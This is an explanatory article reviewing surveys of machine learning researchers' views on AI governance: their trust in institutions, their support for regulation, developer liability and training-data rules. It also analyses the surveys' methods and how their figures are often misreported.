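# What machine learning researchers think about AI governance, regulation and the pace of development

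## Who is surveyed and what the surveys measure

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) depends on it. Since 2019 several teams have surveyed people who publish research in the field about AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and professional customs that shape how companies and states develop and use the technology. The teams have asked which institutions researchers trust, what governments should regulate, what should stay unpublished, whether researchers should do military work, and how fast the field should move. Surveys of AI experts go back to at least 2009, but most early ones collected predictions, typically of the year in which machines would match people at some task.

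Researchers are asked about governance mostly for practical reasons. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who work close to the technology are well placed to notice new risks and devise technical fixes, and that they can choose employers whose values they share. Some advise governments. Researchers also set norms for their profession. In 2020, for example, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a statement of societal impact with each paper and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. Zhang and colleagues see precedents in the scientific communities that developed norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

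It is unclear how far that comparison holds. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) started from the hypothesis that AI researchers help set the technology's direction, but they concede that private capital and national security may matter more.

### Attitudes, forecasts, intentions and actions

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that, by 2035, some army will field lethal autonomous weapons, which pick a target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. This is a forecast, and anyone can check it in 2035. If the same researcher opposes colleagues building such weapons, that is an attitude. The researcher could hold it whether they thought the chance was 5% or 95%, and no later event will show it to be correct. If they say they would resign if their employer took on such a project, that is an intention, while actually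 resigning is an action.

Zhang and colleagues measured both attitudes and intended actions. They asked participants whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country working on autonomous weapons for its military. They then asked opponents to imagine their own organisation taking up the work and to choose from a list of responses, which included doing nothing, signing a petition, and resigning or threatening to resign. Only opponents saw this list, and 42% of them chose the resignation option, equivalent to 31% of all participants.

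Evidence of what researchers actually do has to come from outside the surveys. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used computer vision to detect and classify objects in support of military operations. Thousands signed a letter and several resigned, according to *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), and Google then declined to renew the contract. The protest is not a fair test of the survey answers, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon and many of the signatories presumably did not publish AI research. Still, far more people signed than resigned, which is a reason to read "I would resign" as a strong way of expressing opposition and only weak evidence of how many people would leave.

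Actual survey questions often mix these categories. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (published in a journal in 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that a high rating might mean the respondent finds the scenario likely, disastrous, or both. They also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make the respondent most optimistic about humanity's future. The answer is close to a preference about pace, but it also depends on how the respondent expects things to go at each speed, and the question mentions no law or policy that would change the speed.

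Two surveys can seem contradictory when one measures what worries researchers most and the other measures how likely they think certain outcomes are. Only 3% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, as their greatest worry about AI. In Grace and colleagues' survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results are compatible because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud next year.

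O'Donovan and colleagues object to the forecasting approach itself. In their view, it treats researchers as having special insight into the future and sheds little light on how much they disagree. The two teams are closer on the first point than they sound, since Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill. The second criticism seems overstated, because Grace and colleagues report the spread of answers at length. The objection also has less force when surveys ask about attitudes, since researchers are the best available source on what they themselves favour today, even though they may be poor judges of what 2047 will bring.

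### The main surveys

Most of the evidence on attitudes to governance comes from six surveys. Zhang and colleagues ran the GovAI survey in 2019, named after the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of the University of Oxford. Grace and colleagues ran the AI Impacts survey, named after a research group in Berkeley, and O'Donovan and colleagues ran the UCL survey at University College London. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, pairs a survey of US experts with one of the US public. Aiken, Kagan and Page ran a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, asking industry staff about defense work. The sixth survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, collected answers from 2,352 AI scientists. Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives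 on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), appears to draw on the same data.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who received an invitation | Answers | Reported response rate | Governance topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 16 Sept–13 Oct 2019 | 3,030 authors at two machine learning conferences | 524 | 17% | Trust in institutions, priorities for governance, safety research, publication, military work |
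| CSET | March–May 2020 | About 4,000 AI-skilled staff of US companies | 160 | 4% | Defense-funded projects, trust in AI developers |
| Bao and colleagues | Probably before July 2022 | Corresponding authors of AI articles | 2,352 | 8% | Risks and benefits, who should have a say in regulation |
| AI Impacts | 5–24 Oct 2023 | 20,066 authors from six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | Pace of progress, safety research, concern about future scenarios |
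| UCL | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 | 7.6% | Training data, developers' responsibility, open-source models, industry influence, public funding, speed |
| Pew (experts) | 14 Aug–31 Oct 2024 | 7,933 US-based authors and presenters at 21 conferences | 1,013 | 12% | Extent of regulation, confidence in government and companies, personal control over AI |

Most people in these samples count as AI researchers because they publish or present AI or machine learning work, but some surveys drew on a wider range of venues than others. The GovAI team wrote to researchers with 2018 papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and to some 2015 authors who had taken part in an earlier survey. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may miss industry researchers who build products and seldom publish. The AI Impacts team added three more conferences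 and a journal, and found that authors from the new venues held views similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors.

The UCL team surveyed a still broader group. It collected 43,325 papers from four categories of arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers before peer review, and invited a random sample of the 165,226 people who had written them. This group includes scientists who apply AI to other problems and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the respondents said that their job mostly involves AI, and 32 people said that it does not involve AI at all. Respondents reported working in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), but the questionnaire was available only in English.

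Pew Research Center's survey defines "AI expert" broadly. Pew compiled its list from academic conferences such as NeurIPS, meetings on ethics and fairness, and trade events such as The AI Summit New York, where it used the public list of speakers. Respondents had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. Of the respondents, 40% were students, and 18% had worked on or studied AI for less than five years.

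Aiken and colleagues found CSET's respondents on LinkedIn by their skills, employer and city, so respondents need not have published anything. Their answers are a poor guide to the views of published researchers and perhaps a better guide to those of engineers whom a defense contractor would want to hire, although 160 people is a small sample for either group.

The survey by Bao and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2025, but its answers probably predate ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. Bao's dissertation, defended in July 2022, contains a study with nearly the same title and covers US-based authors. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the survey team contacted corresponding authors through Web of Science, an index of academic journals.

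The reported response rates are hard to compare as they stand. UCL's 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed the 4,260 who had finished and had also ticked the consent box. The AI Impacts team left out of its calculation 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed, while Pew kept in its own 444 people for whom it had never found an address. Dividing the answers each team analysed by the number of people it emailed gives a fairer comparison: about 17% for GovAI, 14% for AI Impacts, 13% for Pew, and 4% for both UCL and CSET. (Grace and colleagues put the number of GovAI invitations at 2,652, which would lift that survey's rate to 20%. The figure of 3,030 comes from the team that ran it.)

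Payment probably explains part of the gap in response rates. The GovAI team gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card by lottery. The AI Impacts team offered everyone $50 after a trial in which the paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, and Pew chose $25 after its own trial. UCL paid nothing. Neither the payments nor the response rates show whether respondents hold the same views as the people who did not answer.

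Comparisons with the public rest on separate surveys. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024, using a standing panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Of the panel members it approached, 91% answered, but the response rate is 3% when it also counts people who declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Pew could not weight the expert answers in the same way because there is no reliable count of the country's AI experts, so the expert percentages describe only the 1,013 respondents. The GovAI team compared its results with a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. O'Donovan and colleagues borrowed questions from 2023 British polls, and they caution against reading too much precision into a comparison between a worldwide sample and a national one.

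### How respondents give their answers

On an agree-disagree scale, respondents choose how much they agree with a statement, such as UCL's "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Reports usually give the percentage who agree, which combines people who agree strongly with those who agree only slightly. Including a middle option also affects the results. A quarter of respondents chose "neither" on the UCL statement that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. When the GovAI team asked whether research institutions should hold serious ethical discussions before publishing risky work, it offered two levels of agreement and two of disagreement, so undecided respondents had to lean one way or choose "I don't know".

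Other questions produce an average score. For trust, the GovAI team used a scale of 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal). The United Nations averaged 1.74, a little below "a fair amount". For military work, the scale ran from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), with 0 for neither.

Very different groups can have the same average on the second scale. If 100 researchers all answer "neither", the mean is 0. If 50 strongly oppose a policy and 50 strongly support it, the mean is (50 × -2 + 50 × 2) / 100, which is also 0. Distinguishing an indifferent group from a divided one requires the full distribution or a measure of spread such as the standard deviation, which is 0 in the first group and 2 in the second.

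Support for surveillance work for intelligence agencies averaged -0.3, which Zhang and colleagues describe as very weak opposition. But 20% of respondents were strongly opposed, a response scored as -2, and they contributed 0.2 × -2 = -0.4 to the mean. The remaining 80% must therefore have averaged slightly above zero. The mean reflects a strongly opposed minority and a roughly neutral majority more than general mild disapproval.

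Some survey questions are forced choices, in which respondents must pick between set options. Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. The answers show the direction of people's worry but not its strength, so somebody terrified of lax rules counts the same as somebody faintly uneasy about them. The UCL team gave respondents three options for training data, the text and images from which AI systems learn: letting companies use anything publicly available, letting creators opt out, or requiring the creator's explicit permission. Such questions are useful to legislators, who also have to pick one rule, but the results depend heavily on which options the survey's designers included.

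Many respondents see only some of the questions, which keeps each questionnaire short. The GovAI team showed each person 5 governance challenges, picked at random from a list of 13, and the AI Impacts team assigned most of its questions to random subsets of respondents. Because the selection is random, the people who rate an item should resemble the whole group of respondents, but there are fewer of them. Each GovAI challenge received at most about 200 ratings. In the AI Impacts survey, 1,329 of the 2,778 participants answered the question on how much priority safety research should get, and 671 answered one on whether public fears stem from misunderstanding. The GovAI rating of trust in the US military among researchers working in the United States comes from only 56 people. For a percentage near 50, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way with 1,000 respondents and about 13 points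 with 56.

Surveys can also use random assignment to run experiments. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to work on a hypothetical project funded by the Department of Defense. They randomly varied the project's purpose (back-office work, humanitarian relief or the battlefield) and its scope (the United States or the world), so any difference in willingness between versions must come from the description or from chance. But with 160 respondents and six versions, each version had at most about 27 readers on average, so only large differences would be distinguishable from chance.

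## Which institutions researchers trust to shape AI

The most detailed evidence is seven years old. In the GovAI survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that an organisation was in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, then rate from 0 to 3 how much they trusted it to do so in the public interest. Many of the organisations listed held no such position in 2019. A researcher could give the United Nations a 2, meaning a fair amount of trust, and still think it would never gain influence over AI.

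### What "trust" can mean

A low rating on the GovAI scale could reflect several different doubts, which the scale does not distinguish. The respondent might doubt an organisation's intentions, for example because they expect a company to put profit ahead of safety. They might think it means well but lacks competence, perhaps because it employs few people who understand the technology. Or they might have no complaint about its present leaders but worry about whether anyone outside could correct or replace them if they did badly.

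The right response to a low trust rating depends on the reason for it. A regulator that researchers consider incompetent could hire engineers. Hiring more engineers would not reassure researchers who doubt a company's intentions, and might make things worse by helping the company pursue aims they dislike. Accountability depends on other things, such as audits, courts and elections.

Researchers who study the general public have tried to separate some of these meanings. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies with three items. One is a general rating from 1 to 7. Another asks whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, which is about intentions. The third asks whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it, which is about competence. No item covers accountability. The study then averages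 the answers, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, so the final score doesn't distinguish trust in companies' intentions from trust in their competence. Someone who gives companies a general rating of 4, believes that they put safety first, and believes that they cannot control what they build scores (4 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 4. Someone who gives the same general rating and is unsure about the other two questions also scores 4.

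*Conditional Values* (2026) treats trust in technology companies, in regulators, in scientific experts and in the competence of an AI system as separate attitudes, so a measure of one cannot stand in for another. People may even welcome AI because they think existing institutions are corrupt and hope that machines will be less so. The GovAI question does well by this standard because respondents rated organisations one at a time, but their answers don't show which kind of trust they had in mind.

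### The 2019 ratings

Researchers placed the most trust in scientific associations, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Both groups had mean scores above 2.0, slightly better than "a fair amount" of trust. The European Union averaged 1.98, the Partnership on AI 1.89 and the United Nations 1.74. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that large technology companies set up in 2016, and its members also include charities and universities.

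Researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but low trust in Facebook and the Chinese technology companies. They also had little trust in national governments and even less in militaries.

Small gaps in this ranking mean little. If 150 people rated each body and their answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, a plausible value on a four-point scale, each mean would have a standard error of about 0.8 / √150 = 0.065, and the difference between two means would have a standard error of about 0.09. The EU's lead over the Partnership on AI is also 0.09, so another sample could easily have reversed their order. The EU's lead over the UN is 0.24, more than two and a half standard errors, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

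The list also compares unlike things. "Scientific associations" is a category, so each respondent could picture whichever association they liked best. Facebook is a single company, and in autumn 2019 respondents could remember the news, eighteen months earlier, that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The score for scientific associations might have been lower if the question had named a particular one, with its own budget and disputes.

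Respondents' high trust in the EU and low trust in national governments is an odd combination, given that national governments make many of the EU's decisions. Accountability may be part of the explanation, because member states have to bargain with one another and no single government can easily use the EU for its own ends. Or respondents may have associated the EU with its data protection law, which had applied since May 2018, and national governments with spying and armies.

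### Changes since 2019

The organisations rated in the survey have changed enough that the ranking is now best read as a record of opinion in 2019. OpenAI is the clearest example. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019, six months before the survey, it set up a company under the non-profit's control in which the earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their money. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits and turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors but held only about a quarter of the shares after the change.

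A researcher who trusted OpenAI in 2019 because it answered to a charity might accept the new arrangement or see it as a betrayal, and the 2019 rating does not show which reaction is more common. It is also unclear how many respondents knew about the March 2019 change when they answered, so some may have rated OpenAI as a pure non-profit when it no longer was one.

Facebook has since become Meta, the United Kingdom has left the EU, and the EU has passed a general law on AI. Other companies, such as Anthropic (founded in 2021) and Mistral (founded in 2023), are too young to have been on the list. The heads of both companies, along with those of OpenAI and DeepMind, joined G7 leaders when they discussed AI in June 2026, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

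### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have asked researchers the GovAI question again. More recent surveys include narrower questions about particular institutions, and their results are only partly comparable with those on the 2019 scale.

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% of the US experts Pew surveyed in 2024 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. University experts were more sceptical of companies than other experts were.

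The two figures measure different things, since "effectively" is mainly about competence and "responsibly" is mainly about intentions and conduct. An expert who considered officials honest but incompetent, and companies capable but reckless, would count towards both percentages. Because 53 and 55 add up to 108, at least 8% of the experts must have lacked confidence in both institutions, and the overlap could be as high as 53%. The published percentages therefore don't show whether the experts broadly distrust both institutions or split into two camps, each wary of a different one.

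Low confidence in the government also does not imply opposition to regulation. The same experts more often feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The figure for the government is probably more out of date than the one for companies, because Pew finished its fieldwork before the change of presidential administration in January 2025. In 2024, Republicans among the public were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that this had reversed by February 2026. The public's ratings of "the US government" therefore depend partly on who is running it. The same may well be true of experts' ratings, but there is no later expert survey to check.

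O'Donovan and colleagues report that a majority of respondents to the UCL survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. A researcher can trust a company and still think it has too much influence. They might, for example, think that Google is well run but want other people to choose the field's problems.

In the UCL sample, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. If two thirds of that group had agreed with the statement, they would have made up a bare majority of the whole sample (0.66 × 77% ≈ 51%) without any support from respondents in industry or government. Academics also have a stake in the answer, because companies compete with them for staff and for the power to decide what the field works on. The complaint may still be right, but the majority does not show that industry researchers have turned against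 their employers.

Few respondents named industry power as their main worry about AI. When the UCL team asked what worried them most, 3.9% of answers mentioned power in the hands of a few dominant actors, 3.2% development for profit, and 2.1% the conduct of big technology companies. Together these make up at most about 9% of answers, because the team could file one answer under up to three headings. Many researchers seem to agree that industry has too much influence when presented with that statement, but not to see it as the main problem with AI.

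According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), researchers want public involvement "downstream, not upstream". In studies of science policy, upstream usually means the early stage of deciding what to research, and downstream the later stage of deciding how to use the results. On that reading, researchers who object to companies setting the agenda would mostly prefer that researchers, rather than the public, set it.

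In a survey for AAAI, 82% of respondents thought that AGI should be under public control if private companies develop it, according to The Decoder's 2025 news report *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% were in academia and 53% in North America. They chose which of the topics in AAAI (2025) to answer questions about, and only 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body). The 82% may therefore come from a self-selected part of an already small sample.

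The result seems to conflict with the low trust in governments that Zhang and colleagues found. The breadth of the term "public control" may partly explain this. One respondent may have pictured a national agency and another an international laboratory, which would be close to the type of body that scored above 2.0 in 2019. The question also compares public with private control of an extremely powerful system, and someone who has little trust in governments might trust a company that owns AGI even less. Respondents worried mainly about accountability may also prefer public control because voters can remove a government.

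### Do researchers trust the bodies that have no power?

The organisations that researchers trusted most in 2019 had very little power over AI. Scientific associations ran conferences and journals, and AI had no equivalent of CERN. Companies were training the most capable systems, and governments could legislate. The AAAI report describes the same mismatch in 2025: academia is a natural home for work on ethics and safety because it has no duty to shareholders, but the leading models are too large and expensive for academics to build.

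Foreign policy experts mostly do not expect power to shift towards the institutions that researchers trust. Brandt and Segal report on a survey of 350 such experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Almost 70% thought that the leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. These are forecasts, and the respondents were not AI researchers, but the answers concern the kind of influence that the GovAI question asked people to imagine.

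Perhaps researchers trust scientific associations because these associations control so little. A body with no power over AI cannot build up a record of misusing that power. The GovAI question was meant to avoid this problem by telling respondents to suppose that the organisation did have influence. But they still had to judge it from its past, and a scientific association's past consists largely of reviewing papers and organising conferences. If an association could decide who may train a large model, it would attract lobbyists, lawsuits and ambitious candidates for its presidency, and within a few years it might have little in common with the organisation that respondents rated.

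Distrust of power explains the top of the ranking but not the lower part. Researchers trusted most Western technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, more than the Chinese ones, which had less influence over AI worldwide. Facebook scored worse than the other American giants, though it was not obviously more powerful. The EU fits the explanation least well. By 2019 it could fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking data protection rules, a power that few bodies on the list could match, yet its average trust score was still 1.98.

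Researchers' trust in the Partnership on AI is harder to interpret. They trusted it almost as much as the EU, even though Facebook, which they distrusted, was one of its founders. The charities and universities among its members may have reassured them, as may its stated public purpose. It is equally possible that they were reassured because the Partnership could not force its members to do anything.

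Researchers may also trust people like themselves, since they run the scientific associations and would presumably staff any international laboratory. This probably raises the scores somewhat, but evidence from outside the profession suggests that it is not the main cause. US adults also put international scientific organisations first when the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide on its development. The public also trusts the EU. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted it to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That polling took place in 2025, after the EU had passed its AI law, so the EU still led with the public after using its power to regulate.

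The aims and incentives of the rated bodies seem to explain most of the ranking. Researchers gave low scores to organisations that exist to fight wars and higher scores to those with neither shareholders nor an army. The top-rated bodies probably also scored higher because they have little power, but nobody has measured by how much. An experiment could do so by asking half of the respondents to rate a scientific association as it is today, and the other half to rate it after reading that it had a large budget and the legal authority to license the training of large models. If the second group trusted the association less, the difference would show how much of its score depends on its lack of power.

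Advocates of a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded international laboratory that would build advanced systems, can fairly cite the 2019 ratings as a sign that many researchers would welcome such a laboratory when it opened. The ratings are much weaker evidence that researchers would still trust it after it had spent ten years deciding who gets to build what.

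## Support for government regulation and specific rules

Reports on what researchers think about "regulation" often merge several different views, although most survey questions measure only one of them. A researcher can think that AI-assisted fraud is a serious problem and still want banks to deal with it instead of the state. Another may want the state to act but expect the present government to do too little or too much, and someone who fears it will do too little can still dislike the bill that legislators have written.

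### How much the problems matter

In the GovAI survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how important it was to manage 13 AI-related problems. Most averaged close to 2.5. Competition between the United States and China was rated lowest, at about 1.8.

Many scores are close to 2.5, and each is based on no more than about 200 ratings, so the order at the top means little. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.7, two problems' scores would have to differ by roughly 0.14 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap of 0.7 between the typical problem and US-China competition is far too large to attribute to chance.

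Zhang and colleagues suggest that the item's wording may have caused its low score. That seems plausible, because competition between two countries is not obviously a harm. It could mean an arms race or two groups of scientists each trying to publish first. A respondent in Toronto or Zurich might also have seen it as a problem for other countries. The score is therefore weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned about military rivalry.

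High ratings for every problem also don't show which problems respondents would prioritize, since they didn't have to choose between them, or who they think should act. A respondent could give a problem the full 3 points and expect companies or professional bodies to solve it.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked respondents for the one thing that worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Regulation accounted for 4.0% of answers, a category that combined fears of too little, too much and badly designed regulation. One respondent in this category worried about "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions".

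How much concern respondents expressed about data depended heavily on the question format. When they picked harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among their top three. When they described their greatest worry in their own words, 4.0% of answers concerned privacy and only 1.1% concerned training data. Many researchers evidently recognise this as a harm when it is listed, but few consider it their greatest worry.

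### The 41% figure

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It found that 41% agreed with the statement "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments." This result is usually misdescribed as showing that only 41% of researchers want governments to regulate AI.

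Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and the 41% combines the first two groups. It excludes people who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. These people made up less than 20% of respondents on every question in the survey, so between 33% (0.41 × 0.8) and 41% of all respondents agreed at least weakly, and between 47% and 59% disagreed at least weakly.

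The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT launched. Of the 480 people who completed it, Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met this condition. The team recruited largely through Twitter, mailing lists and personal contacts. Americans were overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body.

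Michael and colleagues intended the statement to be weak enough that anyone who favoured any regulation at all could accept it, but not all respondents read it that way. Some commented that their answer depended on whether the statement meant development or deployment, or on what the system was for. Others asked whether it covered general laws, such as those on data privacy and energy use, or only laws written specifically for NLP.

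These ambiguities probably lowered the share who agreed. A researcher who wanted rules for a commercial chatbot but none for university experiments could not fully agree with a statement that covered both development and deployment. The scale had no midpoint, and the instructions listed "depends, leaning negative" as an example of "weakly disagree", so the 59% who disagreed include people with mild or conditional doubts. Michael and colleagues conclude that the result is hard to interpret beyond a general scepticism of government regulation. That conclusion is fair for NLP researchers in mid-2022, but the 59% figure is a poor estimate of how many would have opposed every possible rule.

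The news site Improve the News reported the same survey result as "just 41% of researchers believing AI should be regulated". This leaves out that the question was about NLP systems, that some respondents agreed only weakly, and that others took no side. The first omission matters most, because in 2022 an NLP researcher might have pictured a translation program or a tool that sorts customer reviews, whereas "AI" also covers self-driving cars, face recognition and weapons. The same person could easily want rules for those without wanting any for translation programs or review sorters.

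Other answers in the survey show that researchers can be concerned about a problem without supporting government action on it. Among those who took a side, 74% thought that private firms had too much influence on the direction of the field, and 60% thought that their field should take the carbon emissions from training large models very seriously. Even if a fifth of respondents had taken no side on the statement about firms, 59% of the whole sample would have agreed with it (0.74 × 0.8). At most 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, so at least 18% must have thought firms too influential without agreeing with regulation.

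Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. The average guess about regulation was accurate, but 31% of respondents greatly underestimated support, expecting fewer than 20% of their colleagues to agree.

### Too far or not far enough

In autumn 2024, Pew asked experts whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In the full results, published separately (Pew Research Center, 2025), 56% answered "not far enough", 28% "too far" and 16% "not sure". Among experts who chose a side, two thirds feared too little regulation (56 / 84 = 67%). The chapter by McClain and colleagues gives 21% for unsure experts, but that is the public's figure.

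Respondents were comparing what they wanted from the government with what they expected it to do, so their answers don't necessarily show majority support for stricter rules. A heading in Pew Research Center's summary nevertheless describes experts and the public as wanting more regulation, and O'Donovan and colleagues later wrote of a shared desire for it.

Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban). If two experts both want a 3, the one who expects a 1 will answer "not far enough" and the one who expects a 6 will answer "too far". A third expert who wants an 8 and expects a 9 will also answer "too far", despite wanting much stricter rules than the other two.

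The popular reading is probably right that most people who thought the government would fall short wanted more regulation, since the United States had no general federal law on AI in autumn 2024. The answers don't show how much more they wanted, because an expert who would have been satisfied with a single rule on labelling AI-generated images counts the same as one who wanted every large model to be licensed.

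Pew interviewed 30 of the experts. One, who worked at a nonprofit, wanted limited regulation so that American companies could compete, but thought having no guardrails at all was "wild". This person might have chosen either of Pew's options, or "not sure", depending on what they expected Congress to do.

Because expectations affect the answers, the 56% could also change without any expert changing their mind about policy. Pew finished the survey just before the US election of November 2024. An expert who then came to expect fewer rules from the new administration would have had more reason to answer "not far enough", while one who had feared heavy regulation would have had less reason to report that fear. A repeat survey would need separate questions about what experts want and what they expect.

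For similar reasons, the rise from 41% in 2022 to 56% in 2024, or to 67% if the undecided are left out in both years, is not good evidence that researchers became more supportive of regulation. Michael and colleagues asked NLP authors from many countries whether governments should regulate at all. Pew asked US experts, some of whom study ethics and policy, about what one government might do. ChatGPT and the debate that followed may well have changed researchers' minds, but showing a trend would require asking similar respondents the same question in both years.

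### Regulating use or regulating development

Pew asked about the *use* of AI, whereas the NLP statement covered both development and deployment. Lawmakers also have to choose whether to regulate use, development or both. A rule on use might forbid employers from rejecting job applicants based only on an AI score. A rule on development might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use it.

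The worries that researchers reported to the UCL team were mostly about how AI is used. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam points out that this emphasis fits recent calls from technology optimists to regulate the uses of AI but not its development. Karanam, who sorted most of the UCL answers by hand, also found that few respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case, so it was often unclear who they thought would misuse AI or whether the misuse would be deliberate.

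But a harm is sometimes best prevented somewhere other than where it occurs. One researcher who fears that swindlers will use AI to imitate people's voices might want heavier sentences for fraud. Another with the same fear might want developers to build in safeguards, because a few dozen companies are easier to supervise than millions of users. Both would have answered "malicious use" to the UCL question. The optimists can therefore cite the 25% as evidence of what researchers fear, but not as evidence that researchers share their view of what to regulate.

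However, most researchers in the same survey want to hold developers to account for what happens after release. This suggests that researchers don't generally think responsibility begins with the user.

### Responsibility for harm

About two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be "held responsible" for the systems' real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues had not expected so much support for what they call a strong idea of accountability, because researchers in other fields have often passed responsibility on to users.

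It is less clear what respondents took "held responsible" to mean. If a scammer used a company's chatbot to write messages that tricked a pensioner into sending money, strict liability would require the company to compensate the pensioner even if it had taken every precaution. A negligence rule would require this only if the company had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring reports that scammers were using its product. A legislator might instead make only the scammer pay, leaving journalists, customers and other researchers to criticise the company. The phrase could describe any of these arrangements, which would have very different effects on what companies build.

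People often use "responsibility" in a moral sense. An expert at a private company told Pew Research Center that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that it much affected what they chose to build or how quickly they released it. Someone could criticize companies' conduct in this way without wanting new grounds for lawsuits.

"The people who create AI systems" is also vague. It might mean the company that sells a product, the engineers who trained the model, or an academic whose published method the engineers used. Most respondents worked outside industry, and many probably thought the phrase referred to people other than themselves.

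O'Donovan and colleagues see signs that researchers divide up moral responsibility, so that scientists answer for the research itself and the rest of society answers for what people do with the results. This appears to conflict with the two thirds of respondents who wanted to hold creators responsible. The conflict would be easier to explain if many respondents counted companies as creators and themselves as scientists. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, researchers also disagree with the public about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, so the answers evidently depend on whether the question is about impacts in general or safe use.

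A researcher who firmly supports legal liability might still want other rules alongside it, because courts usually act after the damage and need a victim who can show who caused it. A pensioner can point to a definite loss on a bank statement, but it is much harder to say who should sue over large numbers of invented news stories that leave millions of voters slightly worse informed. Liability is therefore poorly suited to misinformation, which was the third most common worry in the UCL survey.

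The two-thirds figure is therefore good evidence that most of these researchers think developers have some responsibility for what happens after release. It is much weaker evidence that they support a liability law, because the survey did not specify a rule, a standard of care or a defendant.

### Rules for training data

The UCL question on training data is closer to an actual policy choice. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote it in response to copyright disputes. One in four respondents thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% preferred some restriction, either a right for creators to opt out or a requirement that companies get explicit permission, and 5% did not know.

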